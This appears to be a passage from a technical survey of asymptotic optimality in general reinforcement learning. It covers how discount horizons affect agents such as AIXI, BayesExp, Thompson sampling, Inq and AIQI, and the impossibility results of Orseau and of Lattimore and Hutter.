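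Bandits give a less contrived example. In 1974 Gittins and Jones showed that the optimal policy under geometric discounting computes an index for each arm, now called the Gittins index, from that arm's record alone, and pulls the arm with the highest index. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, Frank Kelly proved in 1981 that, under a technical condition on the prior, this policy becomes a rule called "least failures first" as γ tends to 1. The agent pulls the arm with the fewest failures so far and breaks ties in favour of the arm with more successes.

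This rule keeps the two arms' failures equal to within one, so it never stops using the worse arm. If the arms succeed 90% and 50% of the time, the better one fails about once in ten pulls and the worse one about once in two, so the rule pulls the better arm about ten times for every two pulls of the worse one. Its success rate is 10/12, or 83%, instead of 90%. Averaged over arms whose success probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the rule succeeds 59% of the time, compared with 67% for always using the better arm and 50% for choosing at random.

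The limiting policy is poor even though the policies leading up to it are increasingly good. For a fixed γ, the optimal policy starts close to "least failures first" to gather information, gradually departs from it, and finally stays with one arm. As γ rises, the first phase gets longer, and in the limit it never ends. A known finite Markov decision process does not have this problem, because the optimal actions stop changing once γ passes some threshold. An agent that is still learning must also keep track of its evidence, which can take infinitely many forms, so there may be no single threshold that works for all of them.

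Gutin and Farias take a third approach, in which a single agent raises γ as it ages. At step t their agent plans with γ = 1 − 1/t, which gives it a quasi-horizon of t steps, almost the same as under the quadratic discount. The agent also replaces the Gittins index with an approximation that is easier to compute and never lower than the true index. For arms that pay 0 or 1 and a uniform prior, they prove that its regret grows in proportion to log T, with the smallest constant allowed by a lower bound of Lai and Robbins. For an agent that uses exact Gittins indices and raises γ each time its age doubles, they prove a bound of order (log T)³ on the regret averaged over the prior. The best possible rate is (log T)², and they suspect that the gap comes from their analysis rather than from the agent.

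An agent that changes γ in this way does not keep to its earlier plans, which is why Hutter rejected the idea for agents in general. In a bandit, the inconsistency does little harm because every arm remains available after the agent changes its plan.

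## Can a far-sighted agent become optimal in every computable environment?

Hutter originally believed that AIXI could. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), he claimed that AIXI can learn every problem "of relevance" as its horizon goes to infinity, meaning that the probability of a wrong decision tends to zero. In a 2004 book he conjectured that AIXI eventually acts optimally on average in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010. A year later Lattimore and Hutter showed that under the quadratic discount no deterministic agent can achieve the optimality Hutter had conjectured for AIXI.

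Their paper defines two standards. Let V*_k be the best value any policy could achieve at age k, given the history so far, and V_k the agent's own value. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if the gap V*_k − V_k tends to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap

(1/n) · Σ_(k≤n) (V*_k − V_k)

tends to zero as n grows. A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, provided they take up a vanishing share of its time.

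Both standards compare the agent only with what is still achievable after its past actions. An agent caught in an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could now get more reward. Lattimore and Hutter think a learning theory for environments with traps cannot avoid this. Asymptotic optimality is therefore a lenient standard, and the failures below all occur despite that leniency.

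### AIXI can stop exploring

Orseau showed that a Bayesian agent with a fixed prior may eventually stop exploring for good. If the environment later changes in a way that only exploration would reveal, the agent never detects the change.

Leike gives a short proof using an environment with two actions, exploit and explore. Exploiting gives a reward of 1/2. Exploring at age k gives no reward and starts a stretch without reward that lasts until at most 1/k of the discount weight remaining at age k is left. The agent then has the same choice again. At age 100, the stretch takes 90 steps with γ = 0.95 and 9,900 steps under the quadratic discount. The best policy exploits at every step and has a value of 1/2.

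Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often in this environment. Its true value just before each exploration would be at most 1/k. A Bayesian agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour become accurate over time, so the value AIXI expects at those moments would also tend to zero. But AIXI can always choose to exploit forever, which is worth 1/2 in the true environment. That environment is deterministic and no observation contradicts it, so its weight never falls below its prior weight w, and AIXI must expect at least w/2 from exploiting forever. Since AIXI chooses the policy with the highest expected value, the value it expects can't fall below w/2. This contradicts the limit of zero, so from some step T onwards AIXI only exploits.

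A second environment is identical up to step T, but exploring at any step from T onwards gives a reward of 1 at that step and every later one. AIXI receives the same rewards as in the first environment, so it behaves the same way and gets 1/2 forever when it could get 1. The gap is 1/2 at every age from T onwards, so AIXI is not even weakly optimal.

A growing horizon doesn't prevent this. In the previous section's bandit, an experiment took one step, and that step's share of the remaining weight shrank as the agent aged. Here the experiment gets longer as the horizon grows, and it always takes up nearly all of the remaining weight.

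For the second environment to belong to the class, a program must be able to calculate how long the stretch without reward lasts. Orseau therefore assumes that the agent's horizon is a computable function of its age, a condition included in the title of his later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). This is slightly stronger than assuming computable weights, because a series of computable weights can have an incomputable sum. Geometric, power and near-harmonic discounts meet the condition, but Hutter's universal discount does not, because its horizon grows faster than every computable function. Under that discount, a stretch of any computable length eventually takes up a vanishing share of the remaining weight, so the proof fails.

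Researchers disagree about whether the result counts against AIXI. Orseau's 2013 abstract describes AIXI's behaviour as suboptimal in a certain sense but still the most rational. AIXI stops exploring because it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains. An agent that explored more would get less reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's prior. The counterargument is that this average is a good standard only if the prior is good. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't take, so it may never correct a bias in its prior.

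### Strong optimality requires the agent to stop exploring

Orseau's proof covers only Bayesian agents. Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent could do better in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Considering only deterministic environments strengthens a negative result, since an agent that fails in one class also fails in any larger class that contains it.

The first result is that no policy is strongly optimal in this class under any computable discount. In the first environment of the proof, the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. An agent about to play a block of consecutive downs just long enough to cover more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight has a value of at most 3/8, while the optimal value is 1/2. Such a block lasts six steps with γ = 0.95, and slightly more than a third of the agent's age under the quadratic discount. A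 strongly optimal agent can therefore play only finitely many such blocks, and none after some step T.

In the second environment, down gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent has played such a block starting at step T or later. The agent never does, so its value stays at or below 1/2. A policy that played down from now on would receive no reward for at most a quarter of the discount weight and 1 on the rest, so its value would be at least 3/4, always at least 1/4 above the agent's.

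Since this works even for six-step blocks, a short horizon does not help. Strong optimality forces a deterministic agent to stop exploring, and an environment can change afterwards.

The argument does not cover incomputable discounts, because a computable environment may be unable to identify the right block. Lattimore and Hutter think some incomputable discounts probably allow strongly optimal policies, but they expect such discounts to be pathological and unrealistic. However, they mention that Hutter had seriously proposed one incomputable discount, the universal discount. Under this discount, for the same reason that Orseau's proof fails, even a strongly optimal agent could keep playing any block that a computable environment can require.

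The second result is that no computable policy is weakly optimal under any discount. Given a program for the agent's policy, we can write an environment that runs this program at every step. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from the program's output and 0 if it is the same. The agent therefore always receives 0, while a policy that always acts differently would receive 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter credit the idea to Legg's earlier work on prediction.

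Lattimore and Hutter did not think this mattered much in practice, because the environment is about as complex as the agent and is designed only to make it fail, and the world is not generally like that. They made an exception for environments that contain other learning agents, where each side might gain from becoming more complex than the other. The construction fails against a program with access to random numbers, because no environment can calculate the program's next action. They did not know whether such a program could be weakly optimal, but thought it unlikely.

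### The quadratic discount rules out weak optimality too

The third result also covers incomputable policies, and it depends on the length of the horizon. Under the quadratic discount, no policy is weakly optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments.

In the first environment, up pays 1/2 and down pays 1/2 − ε, for some ε between 0 and 1/2. The optimal value is 1/2. Suppose the agent plays down at every step from t to 2t. At an age k within this block, the steps from k to 2t carry a share of

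1 − k/(2t+1)

of the remaining weight. The share is about half when the block begins, and it is still more than a quarter at age 1.5t. During the first half of the block, then, the agent's value is more than ε/4 below optimal. The first half of the block lasts t/2 steps, a quarter of the agent's life up to step 2t. The average gap at step 2t is therefore at least ε/16.

That bound understates the gap, because the agent's value is also reduced in the second half of the block and at the steps before t when the block is already within its horizon. Counting these steps brings the average gap at step 2t to about ε/4.

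Spacing the blocks further apart does not help, because each block still lasts as long as all the steps before it, even if the blocks start at steps 1,000, 1,000,000 and 10^12. If the blocks recur forever, the average gap keeps returning to at least ε/16 and does not tend to zero. A weakly optimal agent must therefore eventually stop playing them, so there is a step T after which it never begins a run of playing down at every step from t to 2t.

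The second environment is the same as the first until the agent completes such a block with t at least T. From the step that completes the block onward, down always gives a reward of 1. (The published definition mistakenly swaps the rewards for up and down before that step, but the inequalities in the proof use the rewards given here.) The agent never completes a block, so its rewards are the same as in the first environment and its value is at most 1/2.

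At any age k from T onwards, a policy that knew the environment could play down from then on. The steps from k to 2k − 1 carry exactly half of the remaining weight and pay 1/2 − ε each. The steps from 2k onwards carry the other half and pay 1. Hence

V*_k ≥ ½ · (½ − ε) + ½ · 1 = ¾ − ε/2

With ε = 1/4, the optimal value is at least 5/8, and the agent's value is at least 1/8 below the optimum at every age from T onwards, so the agent isn't weakly optimal in the second environment.

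The second environment contains only one fact about the agent, the number T. A program can include any particular number, however hard it was to find, so the environment is computable even when the agent is not. The argument therefore applies to incomputable agents too, unlike the one against computable policies.

The theorem is less damning than it may sound, because it requires the gap to be exactly zero in the limit. If ε = 0.01, the agent loses 0.01 in reward each time it chooses down. An agent that played widely spaced blocks would find the large reward in the second environment and earn 1 from then on. In the first environment, its average gap would be close to zero most of the time and rise to about 0.0025 at the end of each block. This agent does not meet the definition, though by most practical standards it is better than one that never explores again.

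Leike stresses that the first and third results hold only for deterministic policies. If the agent makes random choices, the last block may come at a different step on each run, so no single T works for every run. The gap is also a difference between expected values, so an agent that decides at every step whether to keep exploring can complete a long block without ever having expected to, and its value need not fall far. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that such an agent can let its probability of exploring tend to zero and still explore infinitely often. They use this to achieve strong optimality with a bounded horizon.

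### What works under geometric discounting

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly optimal in the same class with probability 1. The agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments, and its model is the first one that fits its entire history. Most of the time it follows the policy that would be optimal if the model were true. At step k, it starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/k. The burst lasts log k steps, during which the agent chooses between its two actions by flipping a coin.

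The agent changes its model only when an observation contradicts it, and never returns to a model it has rejected. The true environment is on the list, so the agent can't move past it and must eventually stop changing models. The final model may still be wrong about actions the agent rarely takes.

Suppose it is wrong in a way that matters, so that at a non-vanishing share of ages the model's policy is more than 0.1 worse than the optimal one. With γ = 0.95, 95% of the weight lies on the next 59 steps. If the model correctly predicted the next 59 steps both under its own policy and under the truly optimal one, its estimate of each value would be off by at most 0.05, and the policy it prefers could be at most 0.1 worse than the best. At every bad age, then, at least one of these two courses of action would contradict the model within 59 steps. (The published lemma considers only the truly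 optimal course. That isn't quite enough, because a model may also go wrong by overrating its own policy.)

A long enough burst that starts at a bad age has a probability of at least 2^(-59) of following the revealing course by chance. The sum of 1/k over a non-vanishing share of all ages is infinite, so infinitely many bursts start at bad ages. With probability 1, one of them follows the revealing course and the agent rejects the model. This contradicts the assumption that the model was final, so it can't have been wrong in this way.

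Exploration affects very few of the agent's steps. In its first million steps, the agent starts about 14 bursts, which take up roughly 100 steps in total. Even counting the 59 steps before each burst, when the burst lies within the agent's horizon, exploration affects fewer than 1,000 steps. The affected share keeps falling, so the average gap tends to zero.

The proof gives no useful estimate of when the agent will do well. Bursts reach 59 steps only at an age of about 4 × 10^25. If only one course of action would reveal the error, the agent needs around 2^59 attempts. Bursts become so rare that the agent's age would have about 250 quadrillion digits by the time it made that many attempts.

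### Why the same method fails with a linear horizon

The agent has to explore in bursts. If it explored one step at a time, again with probability 1/k, the chance of exploring at two consecutive steps would be about 1/k². These chances have a finite sum, so it would happen only finitely often. An environment that began at some late step to reward two down actions in a row could then keep this agent from becoming optimal. Leike generalizes from such examples that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon.

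When the horizon is constant, bursts of log k steps eventually exceed it but take up a vanishing share of the agent's time. When the horizon is proportional to age, bursts of log k steps are far too short to uncover a reward that takes another k steps to reach. If the agent lengthened its bursts to k steps and still started them with probability 1/k, the expected number of exploration steps would be (1/k) · k = 1 for every step of its life. Starting bursts less often would reduce this number, but even one burst of that length damages the average, as the blocks under the quadratic discount show.

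Randomness does not explain the difference between the two discounts. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the geometric policy can replace its coin flips with a fixed sequence that passes every computable test of randomness. This makes it deterministic, which is the kind of policy that the theorem on the quadratic discount rules out.

The policy is incomputable in either form, since no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else. A computer with a source of random numbers could run the policy for smaller classes that a program can list, such as finite-state Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

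A geometric agent reaches weak optimality partly because its discount makes the standard easier to meet, so reaching it does not show that short-sighted agents do better. Suppose a geometric agent with γ = 0.95 is in the second environment from the quadratic proof, with ε = 1/4, and knows everything about it. At age 100, playing down until the reward of 1 arrives would take 100 steps and be worth about 0.254, while playing up is worth 0.5. The optimal geometric policy is therefore to play up forever, and an agent that never explores satisfies the definition even though it receives half the reward it could have had in the long run.

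### Why ergodic classes are different

These results are consistent with the previous section, where a Bayesian agent with quadratic discounting was self-optimizing in every countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes. The agent succeeded there because the learning time stays fixed while the horizon grows. In the environment with the blocks, an agent at age k needs about k more steps to find out whether down has become worthwhile, and those steps carry half of the remaining weight however large k is.

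The agent can unlock the reward of 1 at any age, so none of its earlier choices does lasting harm, and traps do not explain the failure here. The environment has infinitely many states, because its state must include the current step and when the latest run of downs began.

The two kinds of result also use different definitions. A self-optimizing policy, in Hutter's (2002) sense, must approach the optimal value whatever the earlier actions were, while an asymptotically optimal policy has to do so only on the histories it produces itself. Lattimore and Hutter call the first requirement substantially stronger.

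The geometric policy meets only the weaker requirement, because it has to choose its own actions in order to learn. Suppose someone else had controlled the agent until now and always played up. The policy would take over with a model that might be quite wrong about down, and it would rarely explore, so its value could be far from optimal. The same would be true of any later handover, since a history of nothing but up contains no evidence about down.

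This explains how a weakly optimal policy can exist for geometric discounting although AIXI isn't one. By Hutter's theorem, AIXI is self-optimizing in any class that has a self-optimizing policy, and Lattimore and Hutter note that a version for average gaps also holds. Since AIXI is not even weakly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, no policy is self-optimizing there, even on average, under a discount with a computable horizon.

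According to Leike, the theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's 2005 statement does not make explicit how the histories arise. In Leike's version, some policy π generates the history by acting in the true environment. The sequence of policies from the previous section needs to approach the optimal value only along this history for AIXI's value to approach it there too. AIXI can therefore learn enough from another agent's exploration, though it might not have explored enough by itself.

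Exploring systematically up to some step and then switching to AIXI doesn't yield strong optimality. Leike explains that the right time to switch depends on how close AIXI's value has come to the optimum, which the agent can't check without knowing the true environment. Lattimore and Hutter suggested giving AIXI a permanent exploration component like the one in their geometric policy. They believed that this would make AIXI weakly optimal and that a proof should not be too hard, but they left the question open.

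### How long a horizon is too long?

Lattimore and Hutter proved their positive result for constant horizons and their negative result for a single discount with a linear horizon, but they expected both to hold more generally. They thought weak optimality should still be possible if the horizon grows no faster than a multiple of log k, provided the agent makes its bursts longer and adjusts how often it starts them.

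These two changes may not be enough for every multiple of log k, because the agent explores by flipping coins. It takes a particular sequence of h actions with probability 2^(-h). If h is log₂ k, this probability is 1/k, and an agent that explores often enough can still expect to find the right sequence again and again. If h is twice as long, the probability is 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so the agent may never find the sequence even if it starts a burst at every step. To avoid this problem, the agent could pick an environment from its list at random for each burst and follow that environment's optimal policy. It would then pick the true environment with a fixed probability, however long the horizon is.

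They believed that weak optimality is impossible for every computable discount whose horizon exceeds some fixed multiple of the agent's age at infinitely many ages, though they expected the proof to be messy. Lattimore proved a theorem of this kind in a 2013 thesis. As Leike states it, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in this class unless the ε-effective horizon is sublinear for every ε. All power discounts fail this condition, even those whose horizon is a small multiple of age. For example, the discount k^(-3) has a half-weight horizon of only 0.41k, but it fails along with the quadratic one.

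Lattimore and Hutter write that if the discount is replaced with a limit on total reward, as in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, all their negative results still hold but their positive result does not. The proof of the positive result needs a fixed number of steps that covers nearly all the value at stake. Without a discount, no such number exists, because an environment can delay its entire reward for any number of steps. They call this unfortunate, since a limit on total reward would have removed the need to choose a discount.

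The two conjectures of 2011 left a wide range of discounts undecided, among them e^(-√k)/√k, whose horizon grows in proportion to √k.

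## How fast may the horizon grow in later optimality results?

For deterministic policies, Lattimore's 2013 thesis largely settled the question the 2011 conjectures left open. According to Leike, the thesis contains both the impossibility theorem for horizons that are not sublinear and an agent, BayesExp, that is weakly optimal whenever the horizon is sublinear and never shrinks. BayesExp works in every countable class of environments, including those that involve chance. A deterministic policy can therefore be weakly optimal under the discount e^(-√k)/√k.

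Later agents meet other standards of optimality. Thompson sampling, which randomizes, works with a horizon of any length, while the agents with the strongest guarantees require a bounded horizon.

### BayesExp

BayesExp acts like AIXI most of the time but sometimes stops to explore. At age k, it calculates the most information it could gain over its ε_k-effective horizon if it ignored rewards and only tried to learn which environment it is in. This gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, measured in bits. If it exceeds the threshold ε_k, the agent follows the most informative policy for that entire horizon. Otherwise, the agent takes one step as AIXI would and calculates again. The threshold tends to zero as the agent ages.

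In the bandit with fixed payoffs, suppose the agent assigns probability 0.001 to the risky arm being good. A Bayesian agent with γ = 0.99 never tries that arm. One pull would remove all 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so BayesExp pulls the arm once ε_k has fallen below 0.011. Noise does not count toward this measure. For example, an agent that knows a coin is fair learns nothing about its environment from watching the flips, even though each flip produces one unpredictable bit.

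The theorem requires H_k(ε_k)/ε_k to be o(k) so that the expected fraction of time spent exploring tends to zero. If the prior has finite entropy, that entropy bounds the information the agent expects to gain over its whole life. Each exploration phase up to age k has an expected gain of more than ε_k bits, so the expected number of phases is at most the entropy divided by ε_k. Each phase lasts at most H_k(ε_k) steps, so under the agent's own beliefs, the expected number of exploration steps by age k is at most the entropy times H_k(ε_k)/ε_k.

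For the discount e^(-√k)/√k, a threshold of ε_k = k^(-1/4) works. It gives a bound of 9% of the agent's life per bit at age 10^8 and 0.2% at age 10^16. Leike notes that a suitable threshold exists for every sublinear horizon. Under the quadratic discount, no threshold works, because a single phase at ε = 0.05 lasts 19 times as long as the agent has lived.

Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 policy explores by choosing actions at random, so its chance of trying any particular sequence of actions falls exponentially with the sequence's length. BayesExp instead computes the most informative course of action and follows it, so it can handle horizons that grow much faster than log k.

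### Predicting a policy's value and finding the best policy

Learning what one's own policy is worth is much easier than finding the best policy. For the easier task, the agent only has to predict the results of what it actually does. Leike distinguishes three ways in which such predictions can become accurate, or "merge" with the truth:

- Strong merging means that the predictions become accurate for all future events at once, however distant.
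- Weak merging means that they become accurate for the next d steps, for each fixed number d.
- Almost weak merging means that they do so on average over time, with occasional lapses.

Strong merging makes the agent's estimate of its own value converge to the true value under any discount. For weak merging, Leike proves this only for bounded horizons. Almost weak merging also needs a bounded horizon, and even then only the average error tends to zero.

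Laplace's rule shows why weak merging is not enough for a growing horizon. It estimates a coin's probability of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), and it merges weakly with a coin of any bias. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads exactly 5,000 times in 10,000 flips. The rule's probabilities for the next ten flips are almost exactly right. But the chance of between 4,950 and 5,050 heads in the next 10,000 flips is 69%, and the rule gives 52%, because it still assigns probability to slight biases, whose effects add up over many flips.

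Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step after those flips if the count falls in that range, and 0 otherwise. The agent's value under the quadratic discount is 0.34, but the rule predicts 0.26. The error persists with more flips because the number of flips within the horizon grows as fast as the number already seen. It would vanish with more flips if the horizon were fixed.

AIXI does not have this problem. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a Bayesian mixture merges strongly with the true environment if it gives that environment positive weight. AIXI therefore learns the value of its own policy under every discount, including the quadratic one, although it is not even weakly optimal.

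Leike uses what he calls a dogmatic prior to show how wide the gap between the two tasks can be. This prior assigns a very high probability to environments that never give any more reward once the agent departs from a particular policy. AIXI then keeps to that policy as long as it expects more than a small reward from it. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI accurately learns that its average reward is 1/3, but it never finds out that random guessing would average 1/2.

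To find the best policy, then, an agent needs accurate predictions about policies it is not following. The agents in this section get these predictions in different ways, and the method determines how long a horizon each agent can have.

### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling for two-armed bandits in 1933. In Leike's version for general environments, the agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs, and acts for an ε_k-effective horizon as if that environment were the true one. It then updates its beliefs and draws again. The number ε_k tends to zero, as in BayesExp.

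With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, the agent draws a new environment every 59 steps. Under the quadratic discount, an agent that draws at age k draws next at age k/ε, so with the same ε, its age at each draw is 20 times its age at the previous one.

Leike proves that this agent is optimal in mean in every countable class of environments, which means that the expected gap between the optimal value and the agent's value at age k tends to zero as k grows. The theorem does not limit how fast the horizon may grow.

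In deterministic environments, the agent may draw an environment that predicts more reward than the true environment offers. Following its optimal policy then brings less reward than predicted, which is evidence against it. An environment that predicts too little reward is harder to rule out, since its optimal policy may lead to exactly the rewards it predicts. But the agent keeps a chance of drawing the true environment instead, and the rewards are then higher than would be possible in the pessimistic environment.

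Disappointing rewards may just be bad luck, which complicates this argument, so the full proof takes another route. It starts from the strong merging of the agent's predictions about its own behaviour. With some lasting probability, the agent follows the optimal policy of each environment that keeps a substantial weight, so accurate predictions about its behaviour must also be accurate for each of these policies. A horizon may extend past the next draw, so the proof allows for the agent drawing the same environment twice in a row.

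Let μ be the true environment, ρ the one the agent has drawn, and π_μ and π_ρ their optimal policies. Once the predictions of μ and ρ are close enough for both policies, the values satisfy

V_μ(π_μ) < V_ρ(π_μ) + 3β ≤ V_ρ(π_ρ) + 3β < V_μ(π_ρ) + 6β

for a small number β. The outer inequalities hold because μ and ρ make similar predictions, and the middle one because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. The agent's current policy π_ρ is therefore within 6β of optimal in the true environment. Strong merging covers the entire future, so the argument works however fast the horizon grows.

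### Why optimality in mean survives a linear horizon

Under the quadratic discount, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, but Thompson sampling is optimal in mean. This is partly because Thompson sampling randomizes and partly because optimality in mean averages over chance.

Without randomization, optimality in mean would be no easier to achieve than strong optimality. A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment has only one possible history, so its expected gap equals its actual gap. By the 2011 theorem, this gap cannot tend to zero in every computable environment.

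The environments from the argument against weak optimality illustrate what averaging over chance does. In the plain environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 1/4. Environment T has the same rewards, except that down gives 1 forever once the agent has played down at every step from t to 2t, for some t of at least T. Suppose that the plain environment is the true one, and that the agent's prior gives it a weight of 1/2 and gives each environment T a weight of 1/(2T(T+1)).

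An agent that plays down from step 100 to step 200 without success has ruled out environments 1 to 100. The remaining environments have a total probability of 1/102, so the agent has about a 1% chance of drawing one of them next time. With ε = 0.1, each draw multiplies the agent's age by ten, so the next attempt will typically come at an age with dozens of digits. The chance that the agent is exploring therefore tends to zero as it ages, and so does the expected gap.

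But the agent never stops exploring. Until it rules out environment T, each draw selects T with probability at least T's prior weight. The agent makes infinitely many draws, so with probability 1 it eventually rules out every environment T, which takes infinitely many blocks of down. Each block lasts as long as the agent's whole life before it, so each one raises the agent's lifetime average gap back to a fixed positive level.

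Thompson sampling with the quadratic discount is thus not weakly optimal in this class. Leike left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal in general, though Cohen and colleagues later described it as weakly optimal. At any given late age, almost all of these agents would be acting well, but a single agent's lifetime average would be spoiled again and again, however long it ran.

Even with a bounded horizon, Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In Leike's counterexample, exploration requires two special actions in a row. After the first, turning back would be best, but the agent is committed to the environment it has drawn and takes the second. At γ = 0.95, this lowers its value by about 0.024. This happens infinitely often with probability 1, so the gap from the optimal value does not tend to zero along the agent's history.

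The guarantee for long horizons also gives little information about how soon the agent acts well. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.99, and exactly one of 100 other arms gives 1 while the rest give 0. Leike uses a bandit of this kind to contrast Bayesian agents with Thompson sampling. A Bayesian agent with γ = 0.95 and a uniform prior stays with the 0.99 arm. A Thompson sampler always draws an environment in which one of the other arms is best, and it tries about 50 arms before it finds the right one. With ε = 0.05, each wrong draw lasts 59 steps under the geometric discount, so the wrong draws take about 3,000 steps in total. Under the quadratic discount, 50 wrong draws would take the agent to an age of 20^50, or about 10^65.

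### From optimality in mean to low regret

Optimality in mean concerns discounted value, but Leike proves that it also makes expected regret grow more slowly than the number of steps m if the environment and the discount satisfy certain conditions.

The environment must be recoverable. If an agent acts badly up to age k and then switches to the optimal policy, the difference between its expected value and that of an agent that acted optimally throughout must shrink to zero as k grows. This condition is easier to meet with a long horizon. Suppose a mistake can leave an agent ten steps away from the only state that gives reward. With γ = 0.95, the agent loses 40% of its value on the way back, whatever its age. Under the quadratic discount, it loses 1% at age 1,000 and less at later ages. If the horizon grows without limit, every finite Markov decision process is recoverable as long as every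 state can be reached from every other state under some policy.

The discount weights must be positive and never increase, and the horizon must be sublinear. Leike suggests the discount e^(-√k)/√k, which meets these requirements and also has a growing horizon. Geometric discounting meets them too, but it makes recoverability a much stronger condition on the environment.

Power discounts fail the requirement of a sublinear horizon. In the proof, the bound on regret after m steps is

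t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · H_m(ε)

where t₀ is an age after which the policy is close enough to optimal. The last term covers the possibility that the policy with the most reward up to step m gains some of it by ruining its prospects afterwards. For the quadratic discount with ε = 0.05, that term alone is 21m, which is useless because regret can never exceed m. Leike adds that with a linear horizon the agent might repeatedly spend a constant fraction of its horizon exploring, at a cost proportional to its age.

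The theorem nevertheless extends to power discounts. A policy that is optimal in mean can explore at such length only with a probability that tends to zero, and regret is an expectation, so the expected cost is a vanishing fraction of m. A small change to the proof confirms this. Let the policy used for comparison switch to the optimal discounted policy after step m, which does not affect its rewards up to then. Because the environment is recoverable, its value after step m is then almost the same as that of the agent's own policy, so later losses can no longer offset earlier gains. For the quadratic discount, the bound becomes

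t₀ + 3εm

for large m. Since ε can be as small as one likes, regret grows more slowly than m. The same argument works whenever the quasi-horizon stays below a fixed multiple of age.

The conclusion can fail beyond that limit, which is also the boundary in Hutter's theorem on when convergence of the discounted value implies convergence of the average. The blocks near steps e^(n²) from that discussion give a counterexample under the near-harmonic discount. A policy that pulls an arm with reward 0 during the blocks and an arm with reward 1 at all other steps is optimal in mean, but at the end of every block it has lost about half of the reward it could have collected.

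Low regret does not imply optimality in mean. In Leike's example, an agent with geometric discounting pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret grows only logarithmically, but at each of those steps its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimum.

### Strong optimality with a bounded horizon

Cohen and colleagues constructed the first agent that is strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments, including stochastic ones. They call it Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. If Inq's horizon is bounded, the gap between the optimal value and Inq's value tends to zero with probability 1.

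Inq considers "expeditions" of every length. An m-step expedition is the course of action that promises the most information over m steps. At each step Inq may start an expedition or continue one that could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier. It takes the next action of a particular m-step expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, but never more than

1/(m²(m + 1))

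Each length m has m possible starting points, so the probabilities for that length add up to at most 1/(m(m+1)), and the probabilities for all lengths add up to at most 1. When Inq does not explore, it acts as AIXI would.

Unlike BayesExp and Thompson sampling, Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. A ten-step expedition needs ten separate random decisions, each with probability at most 1/1,100, so Inq completes a given one with probability at most 4 × 10^(-31). Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because an agent's value would plummet infinitely often if it committed to long expeditions.

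This is also why the 2011 impossibility theorem for deterministic policies does not apply to Inq. If an agent explores with probability 0.001 at each step, then after five downs in a row it still has a 99.9% chance of returning to its best-known action, so its value hardly falls even when it completes a six-step block.

The optimality proof relies on a prior with finite entropy, which limits the total information available. Inq's chance of following an expedition of any given length m therefore tends to zero, which can happen only if the best such expedition would yield almost no new information. Inq's predictions for the next m steps then become accurate under every policy, including those it rarely follows. If the horizon is bounded, a single m covers nearly all the discount weight at every age, so the policy that looks best to Inq is nearly optimal in the true environment.

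If the horizon grows with age, the agent must predict more and more steps ahead, so accuracy over each fixed number of steps m is no longer enough. For example, suppose that at age k the error in predicting the next m steps were m/(m + k). This error tends to zero for every fixed m, but over a horizon of k steps it stays at 1/2. Exploration causes a similar difficulty, because the agent might still explore many times over a growing horizon even though the total probability of exploring at a single step tends to zero.

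Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments. They leave open whether Inq or a modified version could do so for more far-sighted discounts. Even with a bounded horizon, the guarantee does not protect Inq from traps it enters while exploring.

### A universal agent without a model of the environment

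BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all maintain beliefs about environments. In 2026 Kim and Lee introduced AIQI, which instead predicts its own future return for each action. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small fixed probability τ it chooses at random. For any chosen tolerance ε, with suitable settings, its value eventually stays within ε of the optimal value with probability 1.

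Meeting the standard is not trivial even with this tolerance. Kim and Lee note that, by the 2011 theorem, no deterministic policy meets it for any ε below 1/4. Their own theorem requires a "grain of truth", meaning that AIQI's predictors must include the true distribution of its returns, which depends on AIQI's own behaviour. They can satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves call it.

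AIQI's guarantee requires less exploration and longer predicted returns as the horizon grows. The exploration rate τ can be at most ε(1 − γ)/10, and the steps left out of the predicted returns can carry at most the same fraction of the total discount weight. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the agent may explore on at most one step in 2,000 and must predict returns over at least 149 steps. AIQI keeps these settings fixed for life, so they cannot suit a horizon that grows without limit.

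Kim and Lee extend the result beyond geometric discounting, but only to discounts that meet their sufficient condition for a bounded horizon, which uses a fixed ratio λ below 1. Their proof uses λ in place of γ.

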